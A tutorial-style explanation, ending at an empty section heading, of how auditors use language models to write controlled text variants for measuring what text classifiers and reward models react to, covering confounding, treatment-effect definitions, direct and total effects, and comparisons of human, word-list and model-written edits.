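# Using language models to write controlled text variants for auditing text classifiers

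## Why rewrite texts to test a classifier

A text classifier is a program that takes text and returns a label or a score. Spam filters are classifiers, and so are the systems that websites use to flag abusive comments or suspected fake news. Here the term also covers two newer kinds of system. A reward model scores the quality of a response to a prompt, and developers use these scores in place of human judgement when they train and evaluate language models. A general-purpose language model becomes a classifier when someone prompts it to grade an essay or pick the better of two answers.

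People who rely on a text classifier have reason to check which properties of a text affect its scores. A toxicity filter, for example, should react to abuse and not to the mention of a religion. To check this, an auditor picks one property of the text, the target attribute, and measures the classifier's sensitivity to it, which is how much the output changes when only that attribute changes. Natural texts rarely differ in only one respect, so auditors have a language model (the generator) write a variant of each text in which only the target attribute differs. They then run the classifier on both versions and compare the outputs.

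### High accuracy can rest on the wrong cue

Developers usually check a classifier by measuring its accuracy on a test set, which consists of labelled examples kept out of training. They normally make the training and test sets by splitting one collection at random, so both sets share the same regularities, including accidental ones. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call a decision rule a "shortcut" if it relies on such an accident and so works on data like the training data but fails elsewhere. In their toy example, a network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The training stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the network learned position instead of shape. It did well on test pictures with the same layout, where either rule would work, so its accuracy there could not show which one it had learned.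 When the shapes moved, it did no better than guessing. The paper also describes a pneumonia detector that recognised which hospital system an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate. It performed poorly on scans from new hospitals.

Text datasets also contain misleading cues like the metal token. In SNLI, a well-known dataset of sentence pairs, the task is to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) points out that the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in SNLI's entailment examples. This pattern comes from the habits of the people who wrote the sentences and has nothing to do with entailment, but a classifier can use it to improve its score.

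Relying on style can also make a classifier fail. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) had a language model rewrite texts from an emotion dataset in a formal or casual register, so that formal wording became more common as the emotion went from neutral to excited. After training on these texts, BERT, a small language model from 2018, reached 89.1% accuracy on test texts with the same pattern but only 30.2% when the pattern was reversed.

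Newer systems also have this problem. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in *One Bias After Another*, including the top model on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. The models' accuracy at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones dropped by 22.6% on average when the correct answer opened with an expression of uncertainty. Answer length also affected the rankings, but in different directions. An older model favoured wordy answers to maths questions. Several recent models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, penalised wordiness so much that they preferred some concise wrong answers to long correct ones.

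The RM-Bench benchmark can expose this kind of reliance. A language model rewrites answers into plainer styles, and the benchmark pairs correct answers with incorrect ones across styles. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), the correct answer has the longer or more heavily formatted style in the Easy pairs, and the incorrect answer has it in the Hard pairs. A reward model that relies on length or formatting will therefore do well on the Easy pairs and badly on the Hard ones. *SteerRM* (2026) reports that many reward models perform near chance on the Hard pairs.

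### Why comparing existing texts misleads

Comparing the average scores of labelled positive and negative reviews can give a wrong estimate of how sentiment affects a classifier, because the two groups may also differ in other ways. In *RATE*, a method for measuring what reward models respond to, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) warn of this problem with the example of negative reviews that happen to contain more typos. To use invented figures, suppose a scorer gives 1 to any text without typos and 0 to any text with them, regardless of sentiment. If 80% of the positive reviews and 40% of the negative ones are free of typos, the average scores differ by 0.4, even though sentiment has no effect on the scorer.

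| | Clean (score 1) | With typos (score 0) | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 positive reviews | 80 | 20 | 0.8 |
| 100 negative reviews | 40 | 60 | 0.4 |

The raw gap is 0.4, so an auditor would conclude that the scorer strongly favours positive reviews, even though the true effect of sentiment is zero. Typos are a confounding factor, meaning a property that is correlated with the target attribute in the data and can be mistaken for it. Collecting more reviews does not help, since it would only give a more precise estimate of the same 0.4 gap. Confounding can also hide a real bias. If the scorer deducted 0.4 from every positive review on top of its rule about typos, both groups would average 0.4 and the raw comparison would show no gap.

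If we reverse each review's sentiment without changing its spelling, correctly spelled reviews still score 1 and misspelled ones still score 0, so the average difference in score is zero.

In this example, the auditor could simply compare clean reviews with other clean reviews, because there is only one confounding factor and the auditor knows what it is. But real reviews also differ in length, genre, vocabulary and much else, and an auditor can match texts only on properties that someone thought to measure. A rewritten copy also keeps the properties nobody listed, provided the generator leaves them alone. It doesn't always do so. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o, the OpenAI model they used in 2024 and 2025, nearly always corrected typos without being asked. Such an off-target change, meaning any difference beyond the intended one, can reintroduce confounding.

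Their experiments show both problems. In one, they added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. An opening vowel should make no difference to a reward model, yet the raw comparison showed a penalty for it that grew with the number of typos. Comparing each original with a single rewrite also showed a growing penalty, because GPT-4o had corrected the spelling as it rewrote. In another experiment, they tested a sentiment classifier on reviews sampled so that length was increasingly correlated with positive sentiment. The raw estimate of the effect of length changed with the sampling, while estimates from rewritten pairs stayed near zero.

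There is a related mistake, which is to find a suspicious correlation in the training data and assume that the classifier uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, trained BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on the same collection of sentence pairs and identified ten surface cues that went along with particular labels. They then had GPT-4o edit the cues out while preserving the logical relation between the sentences, and measured how far the predicted probabilities moved. Nine of the ten cues turned out to matter to BERT and only six to RoBERTa. One cue, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, multiplied the odds of its label by ten in the data, and neither model relied on it. Since both models learned from identical data, no amount of study of that data could have revealed the difference between them. (The edits often removed several cues together,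 so the size of each shift is an upper limit on what a single cue contributes.)

### From word lists to language models

Researchers were changing one thing and watching the result long before text classifiers existed. Linguists use minimal pairs, two words that differ in one sound and in meaning, to show that the sound difference matters in a language. Early audits of language software used the same method with word lists and templates. A program would swap "he" for "she", or fill the blanks in a sentence such as "I am a [adjective] [identity]". This is fast and gives tight control, but Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) observe in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* that the sentences tend to look unlike real text. A word list is also unlikely to uncover a problem that its writer had not thought of.

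For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowd workers to revise about 2,500 film reviews. Each revision had to reverse the sentiment, stay coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. Trained on the original reviews, a classifier that weighs individual words scored 80% on originals and 51% on revisions, which is no better than guessing. BERT fell less, from 87.4% to 82.2%. The word-based classifier had learned to treat "horror" as a sign of a bad review and "romantic" as a sign of a good one. The editors had no reason to change those words, so the words stayed in the revised reviews, where they predicted the wrong sentiment.

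Gardner and colleagues preferred to have experts write the edits rather than crowd workers, and in most cases these experts had built the dataset. They made small changes to test examples, usually ones that change the correct answer, and called the resulting groups contrast sets. BERT's accuracy on film reviews fell from 93.8% on the originals to 84.2% on the edited versions. Human accuracy was almost the same on both (94.3% and 93.9%), so the edited reviews were not just harder to read. Gardner and colleagues also note that errors on edited texts show that a classifier makes wrong decisions on some texts similar to the original, but a good score cannot show that all such decisions are right, because nobody can write every possible variant. This limit applies to audits in general.

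Unlike most of the audits described in later sections, both projects made edits that changed the correct label, so a good classifier should have changed its answer too. Auditors testing for effects of tone or authorship usually expect their edits to leave the correct label unchanged, and they treat a change in the output as an error. Their variants resemble adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a classifier err while the correct label stays the same, but auditors do not select variants because they fool the classifier.

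Human editing is slow and expensive. In Kaushik and colleagues' study, workers needed roughly five minutes per review, and the whole study, which also covered sentence pairs, cost $10,778.14. Human edits can also be incomplete. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) points out that workers who rely on simple patterns may change only a few of the features relevant to the label.

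In 2020, Gardner and colleagues thought it very hard to automate edits that change the correct answer, since in most cases this would take a model that could already do the task. Language models soon weakened that objection. Fryer and colleagues gave LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, a comment about headscarves and Muslim women with the instruction "make this not about Muslims". LaMDA produced a comment about yarmulkes and Jewish men. A list of religious terms could easily have missed the headscarves, and swapping words one by one might have left a comment that contradicted itself. Fryer and colleagues still screened the output with automatic filters and human raters before using it to test a toxicity classifier.

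The cost then dropped sharply. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to write 3,000 contrast examples, a tenth of which people checked by hand. Reber and colleagues paid roughly $60 to have 25,000 film reviews rewritten, and then to have the rewrites rewritten. The method is now used to fix models as well as test them. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses GPT-4o to add a feature that a reward model is suspected of favoring, such as redundant elaboration or prestigious-sounding language, to the worse of two answers without improving its substance. The resulting pairs are used as training data to counter the bias.

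### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

Researchers often call a variant a counterfactual because it shows how the text would have read if one thing had been different. They also use the word for the result of a quite different procedure.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed using counterfactuals to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. In their example, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. Ideally, such an explanation describes the "closest possible world" in which the decision differs, meaning the one that requires the smallest change. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, search for such changes in text. Their program blanks out the words with the most influence on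 a prediction, has a language model fill the gaps to suit the opposite label, and runs the classifier on the result. It varies how much it blanks out, keeps the most promising attempts and stops when the prediction flips. On film reviews, it flipped the prediction every time, changing about 17% of the words on average.

In an attribute audit, the auditor instead chooses the change before seeing any output, applies it to every text in the sample and records the result, even when the output stays the same. Fryer and colleagues also count "flips", but a fair classifier could complete their test without producing any.

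A 100% flip rate from a search is mostly evidence that the search kept trying edits until one worked, not that the classifier is extremely sensitive. When Ross and colleagues blanked out words at random instead of choosing the influential ones, the flip rate on film reviews stayed at 100% and only the size of the edits grew, to about 26% of the words. The edits also have no attribute in common. One review may lose an adjective and the next may gain a negation, so an average over them doesn't measure the effect of any particular attribute. The program also keeps only the edits that change the output, while an estimate of average sensitivity must include those that don't. Reber and colleagues make the same distinction between their method, which averages the effect of one attribute over many pairs, and the search for a minimal edit that changes the output.

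With the invented typo scorer, a search could flip the result for every review in the table by correcting the typos or adding one, while an audit of sentiment would return an effect of zero. Both results are correct, but the search has found a cue that an auditor testing only for sentiment would have missed. Ross and colleagues recommend their edits for debugging individual errors and finding quirks of a dataset that a classifier has picked up. An auditor can then make the discovered cue the target attribute and measure its average effect on new texts.

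## Deciding what to vary and what to hold fixed

Before generating anything, an auditor who wants to know whether a scorer favours polite texts has to choose which texts to rewrite, how the generator should make them polite, and which other properties may change along with the politeness. These choices can affect the result, and an auditor who makes them after seeing the scores may, even unintentionally, settle on the ones that give the most striking result.

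### Which texts to average over

Take one text and imagine two versions of it, Y(1) with the target attribute and Y(0) without it. The original is one of these, and the generator has to write the other. If R is the classifier's score, the effect on this text is R(Y(1)) − R(Y(0)). The average treatment effect (ATE) is the mean of this difference over all the texts of interest, which statisticians write with an E for "expected value":

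ATE = E[R(Y(1)) − R(Y(0))]

The name comes from medicine, where the treatment is a drug or an operation. Here the treatment is the attribute. Reber and colleagues also define two narrower averages. The average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) covers only texts that have the attribute to begin with (W = 1), and the average treatment effect on the untreated (ATU) covers only texts that lack it (W = 0):

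ATT = E[R(Y(1)) − R(Y(0)) | W = 1]

ATU = E[R(Y(1)) − R(Y(0)) | W = 0]

An auditor estimates the ATT by removing the attribute from texts that have it, and the ATU by adding it to texts that don't. If p is the share of texts that have the attribute, then ATE = p × ATT + (1 − p) × ATU.

Suppose a reward model gives each of 200 replies to customers a score out of 10. Of these replies, 150 are polite and mostly answer complaints, where a missing apology lowers the score a lot. The other 50 are blunt and mostly answer technical questions, where courtesy matters less.

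| | Mean score when polite | Mean score when blunt | Effect of politeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 polite originals | 7.0 (original) | 4.0 (rewritten) | 3.0 (ATT) |
| 50 blunt originals | 6.0 (rewritten) | 5.0 (original) | 1.0 (ATU) |
| All 200 | 6.75 | 4.25 | 2.5 (ATE) |

Removing politeness lowers the score by 3 points, while adding it raises the score by only 1. A company considering removing politeness from its polite replies needs the ATT, and one considering adding it to its blunt replies needs the ATU. The ATE depends on the mix of polite and blunt replies. With 50 polite replies and 150 blunt ones, it would be 1.5, even though the reward model is the same. Two audits of the same classifier can therefore report different average effects and both be correct.

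Real reward models can be just as lopsided. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, built pairs of prompts that differed only in the stated race or gender of a person, and had a small language model answer them. A reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, then scored each answer, unchanged, under both prompts. Answers written for the male prompt scored 0.379 higher under the male prompt than under the female one, while answers written for the female prompt scored only 0.088 higher under the male prompt. If we count the male prompt as the treatment, the ATT is more than four times the ATU. Demir and colleagues explain the difference as a bonus for answers tailored to the prompt, on top of a general preference for male prompts. An auditor who swapped the prompts in only one direction could not have separated these two effects.

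The formulas treat an attribute as present or absent, so the auditor has to define absence. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) uses two kinds of edit from an earlier medical benchmark. One swaps every sign of a patient's gender for the opposite, and the other removes all such signs. "Female rather than male" and "female rather than unstated" are different comparisons, and a classifier could react to one and not the other.

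Some texts lack the attribute being varied. Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back, which produced a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". They restricted their analysis to datasets where the attribute applies to every text. This avoids such oddities, but the average then describes only texts of that kind.

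### Every rewrite is a bundle

A generator told to make a text "more formal" could choose longer words, expand contractions or restructure the sentences. It might turn "We can't fix it till Monday" into "We cannot fix it until Monday" or "Repair will not be possible before Monday". Suppose a spam filter lowers its spam score by 0.1 when contractions disappear and raises it by 0.1 when impersonal phrasing replaces "we". Formality would then seem to lower the spam score if the generator mainly expanded contractions, raise it if the generator mainly used impersonal phrasing, and have no effect if the variants were an even mix of the two.

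Epidemiologists have a name for interventions of this kind. *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference* (2011) uses "compound treatments" for treatments with many possible implementations, such as preventing obesity. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, give the example of surgery, where a patient's survival may depend on the surgeon. They write Y(a, k) for the outcome if a person receives treatment a in version k. The assumption that the version makes no difference is called treatment variation irrelevance:

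Y(a, k) = Y(a, k′) for every person and any two versions k and k′ of treatment a

If different versions of a surgery would lead to different outcomes for a patient, the patient has no single "outcome under surgery", and the effect of surgery is undefined until someone specifies the version or a mix of versions. Versions can also be interchangeable for one outcome but not for another. Similarly, two ways of making a text formal might be interchangeable for a toxicity filter but not for a program that grades readability.

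Yang and colleagues argue that any edit to a text, even a one-word swap, changes more than the attribute an auditor wants to vary. For example, an auditor can indicate a patient's gender by stating it or by using pronouns, but either edit also changes word statistics and grammatical links that a model may respond to.

Pearl disputes that such effects are undefined. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, he argues that the effect of obesity on mortality does not depend on how a person became obese, because it refers to a hypothetical minimal intervention that makes the person obese. Even if he is right, an auditor still needs an actual text, and a "minimal" rewrite could mean one that changes the fewest words or one that changes the meaning least. In *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs*, Guo, Marmarelis and colleagues (2024) address a narrower question. They estimate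 how one specified transformation, a language model's angrier rewrite, affects people's responses to a post, rather than how anger itself affects them. Their estimate approximates the effect of anger only if the rewrite changes nothing else.

Yang and colleagues list three remedies from the causal-inference literature, one of which is to define the intervention more tightly. Reber and colleagues compare the instruction to make a response "more helpful" with a longer one that adds "providing additional relevant information or clarification". The longer instruction leaves the generator less freedom, but it also changes the attribute under test, since a response can be helpful by being brief. In the spam example, an auditor could ask only for expanded contractions. The result would be easier to interpret but would no longer be about formality in general.

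Auditors can also express the attribute in several ways and check that the effect is stable. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes a partial check. GPT-4 produced four rewordings of the evaluation prompt by translating it into a foreign language and back. The estimated effects of race and gender varied modestly between the rewordings, in many cases by no more than estimation error would explain. This check tested the wording of the request but not different ways of signalling an applicant's race, which would need separate variants. If different ways of expressing an attribute give conflicting effects, the auditor should report them separately, because the classifier is probably reacting to the attribute's components rather than to the attribute as a whole.

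The remaining option is to accept the variety and average over it. VanderWeele and Hernan defend this for surgery, since a patient who cannot choose the surgeon needs to know how surgery turns out on average, and a health service cannot send every patient to its best surgeon. An average over rewrites is useful for a similar reason if the mix of rewrites resembles the texts the classifier will process, but a generator's habits may produce a quite different mix. If the generator expands contractions in nine rewrites out of ten, the average mostly reflects the effect of expanding contractions. Yang and colleagues use a version of this approach and test whether the average effect exceeds that of ordinary paraphrases.

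### Direct and total effects

An attribute can also cause other differences in the text. Suppose an auditor wants to know how a job applicant's gender affects the score a language model gives a résumé. Gender may influence a career, for example because women more often interrupt their work to care for children. When changing the applicant from male to female, the auditor can keep the career history the same or change it too.

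The direct effect of gender on the score is its effect with the career held fixed. The total effect also includes any effect gender has on the score through the career. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, notes that hiring discrimination lawsuits concern the direct effect. He quotes a 1996 US court ruling in which the question is whether the employer would have acted the same had the employee been of a different race or sex "and everything else had been the same".

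An invented scorer gives every résumé 50 points, plus 2 for each year of experience and 3 if the name and pronouns are female. The applicant is a man with 10 years of experience. We assume he would have had 8.5 years if he had been a woman.

| Version of the résumé | Name and pronouns | Years of experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Male | 10 | 70 |
| Text for the direct effect | Female | 10 | 73 |
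| Text for the total effect | Female | 8.5 | 70 |

The direct effect of a female name is a bonus of 3 points, but the indirect effect through experience is −3, so the total effect is zero. An auditor who measured only the total effect would conclude that gender makes no difference to the score.

Such cancellation also occurs with real models. For *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) generated 60,884 résumés to match US population statistics and had language models score them, some of which received the résumés as images. They tested 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and protected attribute. In six of these, significant direct and indirect effects had opposite signs, so the total effect was close to zero.

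To measure the direct effect of gender, the generator should change the name, pronouns and titles and keep every job, date and qualification the same. To measure the total effect, the text also has to describe the career this person would have had if their gender were different, which can't be determined from the original résumé alone. That requires a causal model of how gender affects careers, and a generator without one may rely on a stereotype instead. A text produced from such a model is a structural counterfactual. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) reports both direct and total effects of sex on income for fictional people generated by a language model.

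Yu and colleagues estimate the effects statistically from the whole set of résumés, without rewriting any. They criticise audits that insert demographic details into résumés, because this can break the natural relationships between attributes. That is a good reason not to use such edits to measure total or indirect effects, but an auditor measuring the direct effect wants to break the link between gender and career.

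It still matters which careers the auditor holds fixed. Pearl's "controlled" direct effect gives everyone the same career, while his "natural" direct effect leaves each person with the career they already had:

Controlled direct effect = E[Y(x, z) − Y(x\*, z)]

Natural direct effect = E[Y(x, Z(x\*))] − E[Y(x\*)]

Here Y is the score, x\* is the original gender, x is the new one, z is a career that the auditor picks, and Z(x\*) is each applicant's own career under the original gender. An auditor can measure the controlled effect by putting different names on one template résumé, and the natural effect by changing the names on a varied set of real résumés. If a scorer penalised female names only on résumés with more than 15 years of experience, an auditor using a template with five years would miss the penalty. The natural effect is easier to measure in an audit than in medicine, because a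 classifier can score both versions of a résumé, whereas researchers can't observe the same patient both with and without the treatment.

The auditor also has to decide what counts as part of the attribute and what counts as a consequence of it. In most rewriting audits, the name signals the applicant's gender to the classifier, so any effect of the name counts as part of the direct effect. Yu and colleagues instead treat names and addresses as intermediate factors and measure their influence separately. They still found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 cases where the résumés did not state or show the protected attribute, and they conclude that the models inferred it. But the models received only the résumés, so this effect must also have come through the text, perhaps through details of the names that the analysis lost when it merged rare categories.

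Style raises the same question. A more helpful answer is often longer because it contains more information. The measured effect of helpfulness includes the effect of this added length if the auditor lets length grow, and excludes it if the auditor tells the generator to keep length constant. Added length is therefore an off-target change only if the auditor has decided to hold length fixed.

### When a reaction is an error

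A large effect shows that a classifier reacts to an attribute, but not that the reaction is a mistake. Deducting points for typos is wrong in a sentiment classifier but appropriate in a program that grades spelling. Reber and colleagues expected helpfulness to raise a reward model's score, so finding no effect would have been worrying.

As a check, Yang and colleagues swapped the gender terms in patient descriptions and asked two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 model, "Is this patient male?" The swap changes the correct answer, so a model that gave the same answer both times was wrong about one of the two descriptions. The answer flipped for 87% of the descriptions with the smaller version and 96% with the larger. For the medical benchmark, however, they judge that the patient's gender should not affect decisions such as whether the patient needs to visit a clinic. The benchmark leaves out conditions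 specific to one sex, such as ovarian and prostate cancer.

The same attribute can therefore matter for one text and not for another, so the auditor has to decide for each text. Demir and colleagues sorted 2,582 pairs of prompts by whether the stated race or gender should change the answer. They labelled 1,737 pairs "invariant", meaning both prompts should get the same answer, as with a request for cooking instructions. Another 379 were "dependent", such as requests for notable female or male filmmakers, where the correct answers differ. The remaining 466 were "agnostic", because an answer could reasonably use the information or ignore it, as with advice before a blind date. Even within a single source of health questions, 881 pairs were invariant, 87 dependent and 176 agnostic.

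Hiring law also distinguishes between the ways an attribute can affect a score. Yu and colleagues explain that US employers can defend a disparity that arises from job-related qualifications, but not one that arises from stand-ins for race or sex, such as names and addresses. In 53 of their 120 cases, the attribute had significant effects through both qualifications and stand-ins. They consider which effects are fair to be a normative question, with answers that vary between countries and industries.

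Demir and colleagues also acknowledge that their categories rest on contestable views about when race or gender should matter. They wrote the labelling policy with domain experts and had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, apply it. If another auditor counted the 466 agnostic pairs as invariant, reactions that had been acceptable would count as errors, even though the audited model's answers were the same.

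## Producing the variants

After choosing the target attribute and what should stay fixed, an auditor needs a second version of each text. Auditors have produced these versions using word lists, models trained to edit sentences, general language models that follow an instruction, and human editors.

### Word lists and edit models

The simplest variants come from deleting or replacing listed words. To test a toxicity classifier, Fryer and colleagues found the 20 words that best distinguished comments about a group from other comments, then removed the irrelevant words by hand. Deleting the listed words works well for a phrase like "the Muslim woman", but it left three pairs of empty quotation marks in a comment complaining that an article never mentioned "islam", "islamic" or "Muslim". Replacement usually keeps the grammar intact, but the comment may still refer to the group. A comment about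 "cisgender athletes" is still implicitly about transgender people, since writers seldom use the word "cisgender" otherwise. Templates avoid broken grammar but produce artificial sentences.

Researchers then trained models to make edits. For *Polyjuice* (2021), Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues trained GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, on pairs of original and edited sentences. The user picks a type of edit and can mark where it should go. *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) lists eight types, including negation, insertion, deletion and changing a quantifier. These mostly change grammar and wording, so a user cannot directly ask for a more polite sentence. *AutoCAD* (2022) calls Polyjuice "untargeted" and notes that people still have to label its output. Training such a model to make a new kind of edit requires sentence pairs that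 show the edit, whereas a general language model needs only an instruction. According to *TIGTEC* (2023), many classification tasks have no such pairs.

### A comparison on real comments

Fryer and colleagues gave these methods the same task. Each method had to remove every reference to a particular group from a comment, including implied references, while preserving the comment's meaning and correct label as far as possible. The rewritten comments also had to be fluent and as varied as real ones.

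The originals came from Civil Comments, a collection of about 2 million English internet comments from 2015 to 2017. Fryer and colleagues kept comments of 10 to 45 words that at least 80% of annotators linked to the group and at most 10% considered toxic. They excluded toxic comments because a slur was all that made many of them toxic, and removing it would have changed the correct label. For safety, they only removed references to groups and never asked a model to add any, so their test can measure the effect only on texts that already have the attribute (the ATT).

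LaMDA, the language model in the comparison, received a few examples of unrelated rewrites (one made a sentence scarier), then the comment and the instruction to "make this not about" the group. It wrote up to 16 attempts per comment. A program discarded attempts that differed too much from the original in wording or meaning, and attempts in which a small separate classifier still detected the group. From the rest, it kept the attempt closest to the original. Three authors then rated the variants without knowing which method had produced them. A variant counted as "good" if it was fluent, no longer referred to the group, kept the correct label and scored at least 2 out of 4 for similarity of meaning. A score of 2 allowed small additions or a change of topic.

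The table gives the ratings for 200 comments about Islam, as percentages of the variants that each method managed to return.

| Method | Fluent | No reference to Islam | Good overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting listed words | 46.6% | 87.6% | 33.0% |
| Replacing listed words | 96.5% | 88.7% | 84.5% |
| Polyjuice | 71.2% | 15.4% | 10.5% |
| LaMDA with an instruction | 95.7% | 71.1% | 62.3% |

Replacement did best on comments about Islam, where LaMDA's most common failure was leaving a reference to Islam in the text. Replacement had no advantage for comments about Judaism, transgender people and other LGBQ+ people. Both methods produced good variants for between 35% and 51% of those comments, although the raters saw only 20 replacements per group. The automatic ranking also lowered LaMDA's success rate. Across the four groups, its top-ranked variant failed for 200 comments, but for 105 of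 these a plausible variant ranked lower. Choosing those variants would have raised its success rate to 75%.

LaMDA could handle references that a word list misses. One comment mentioned "JPFO" and explained that it stood for Jews for the Preservation of Firearms. LaMDA replaced both the abbreviation and the full name with the National Rifle Association, whereas a list containing "Jews" would have left the abbreviation in place. LaMDA could also change a comment too much. In a comment speculating about the influence of the Muslim Brotherhood, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, it substituted Democrats, Republicans and the Supreme Court, which changed the topic from foreign influence to domestic politics.

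Fryer and colleagues then scored the good variants with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. Removing the reference to Islam lowered the toxicity score by 0.15 on average with LaMDA's variants but by only 0.08 with word replacement. The replacement list had changed references to Muslims into references to Christians, and Fryer and colleagues suspect that Perspective API gives similar toxicity scores to mentions of any religion. If so, swapping one religion for another would hide most of the increase in score caused by mentioning Islam.

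Finding the problem may not have required a language model, since deleting the listed words lowered the score by 0.17, slightly more than LaMDA's rewrites did. The result seems to depend more on what replaces the reference than on who or what writes the replacement. Each method also failed on different comments, so the averages cover different sets. Deletion mostly worked on easy comments, and replacement succeeded on 98.5% of the same comments. The stronger argument for a language model is that it lets an auditor include harder comments.

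### Human and model edits compared

Human editors can follow an instruction and notice an implied reference. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (2024) describes how researchers give editors detailed rules and examples, then discard edits with too little agreement. Human edits are still an imperfect standard because editors who repeat the same kinds of change can introduce new misleading cues, according to *AutoCAD*.

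*People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher et al., 2023) compared human edits with those of Polyjuice, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and Flan-T5, a small open model. The target attribute was the text's label itself, which the editors had to reverse with as few changes as possible, for example by making a sexist message non-sexist. To check the model edits, two authors labelled 100 per method for each task without looking at the originals.

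| Editor | Average words changed (sexism) | Average words changed (hate speech) | Label not reversed (sexism) | Label not reversed (hate speech) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.4 | 6.7 | n/a | n/a |
| Polyjuice | 1.7 | 1.7 | n/a | n/a |
| Flan-T5 | 2.6 | 2.6 | n/a | n/a |
| ChatGPT | 11.6 | 14.5 | 14% | 42% |
| All three models | n/a | n/a | 57% | 70% |

Most of the failures came from Polyjuice and Flan-T5, which tended to change too little. Flan-T5 turned "Men are more willing to take risks than women" into a claim that men are less willing, which is just as much of a stereotype. ChatGPT usually removed the sexism, but it changed almost five times as many words as the human editors did.

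If 42% of the variants still have the original attribute and their scores don't change, an audit will estimate a true effect of 0.5 as 0.29. Unnecessary changes to the text add other effects, which can raise or lower the estimate.

Sen and colleagues also trained classifiers on the edits and tested them on new datasets. For hate speech, human edits gave the best results and ChatGPT's came second. For sexism, a mixture of human and model edits did best. ChatGPT was far cheaper than people, costing $162.22 in total to edit more than 13,000 texts three times each and label about 100,000 test texts.

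Later results depend on the task. *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals* (2024) reports that language models write fluent edits but have difficulty keeping them small, and that they reverse a text's sentiment more reliably than its hate-speech label or the logical relation between two sentences. Some newer results on hate speech are more favourable to models. In *LLM in the Loop*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues replaced the human annotators who rewrote harmful text with GPT-4o-mini, and found its work comparable to theirs. In *Inclusive Counterfactual Generation*, classifiers trained on model-written edits could outperform those trained on human-written edits.

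The logical tasks remain harder. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, trained classifiers on edits by OLMo 2, an open 7-billion-parameter model. On film reviews, the best classifier reached 93.1% accuracy, against 92.7% with human edits. On pairs of sentences in which the editor changed the second sentence, it reached 44.1%, against 58.4% with human edits. Most of these comparisons measure how useful the edits are as training data. An audit has stricter requirements, because a rewrite that also changes the length or corrects the spelling can still be good training data.

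### Writing the instruction

Sen and colleagues instructed ChatGPT to make as few changes as possible and showed it an overedited example next to a better one, but it still rewrote heavily. A well-written instruction helps, but the auditor has to read and revise the output.

The first draft of the instruction should name the attribute to change in specific terms and say what must stay the same. The auditor then generates a pilot set of perhaps 30 variants and reads each one beside its original. If the generator keeps adding greetings, for example, the auditor adds a rule against greetings and tries again on new texts. The auditor should not look at the classifier's scores during this stage. Once the instruction is final, the auditor runs it on texts that were not in the pilot.

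Suppose a company uses a classifier to rank complaints by urgency, and an auditor wants to know whether polite customers wait longer. One complaint reads: "Third time calling about the broken heater. Your guy didnt show up Tuesday and I had to take the day off. When will someone come?" The rewrites below are invented but typical.

| Instruction | Likely rewrite |
|---|---|
| "Make this more polite." | "Hello, I hope you are well. I am writing about my broken heater. Unfortunately, your technician did not arrive on Tuesday. Could you please let me know when someone might be available? Thank you for your help." |
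| "Make the tone of this message polite. Keep every fact and the order of the facts. Keep the informal style and any spelling mistakes. Do not add a greeting or closing. Stay within three words of the original length. Return only the message." | "Third time calling about the broken heater, sorry. Your guy didnt make it Tuesday and I had to take the day off. When could someone come, please?" |

The first rewrite is politer, but it also leaves out the two earlier calls and the lost day of work, which are good reasons to treat the complaint as urgent. It also corrects "didnt" and lengthens the complaint from 25 words to 37. If its urgency score fell, the auditor could not tell whether politeness was responsible. The second rewrite keeps the facts and the spelling mistake, so a fall in its score would be much better evidence that politeness affects the score.

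When the instruction includes worked examples, the model can copy details from them into its rewrites. Fryer and colleagues tried seven examples specific to transgender people, the last two of which mentioned beauty pageants and a weightlifter from New Zealand. LaMDA's rewrites of 100 comments about transgender people then included 31 references to weightlifters and 22 to New Zealand. The general examples caused no such references and worked about as well, though a few rewrites included bells, snow or trees from those examples.

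Generators also tend to surround the rewrite with remarks such as "here is a rewrite". Fryer and colleagues put the texts in their examples inside curly brackets so that LaMDA would do the same, then used a program to delete everything outside the first pair.

### Settings, repeated rewrites and refusals

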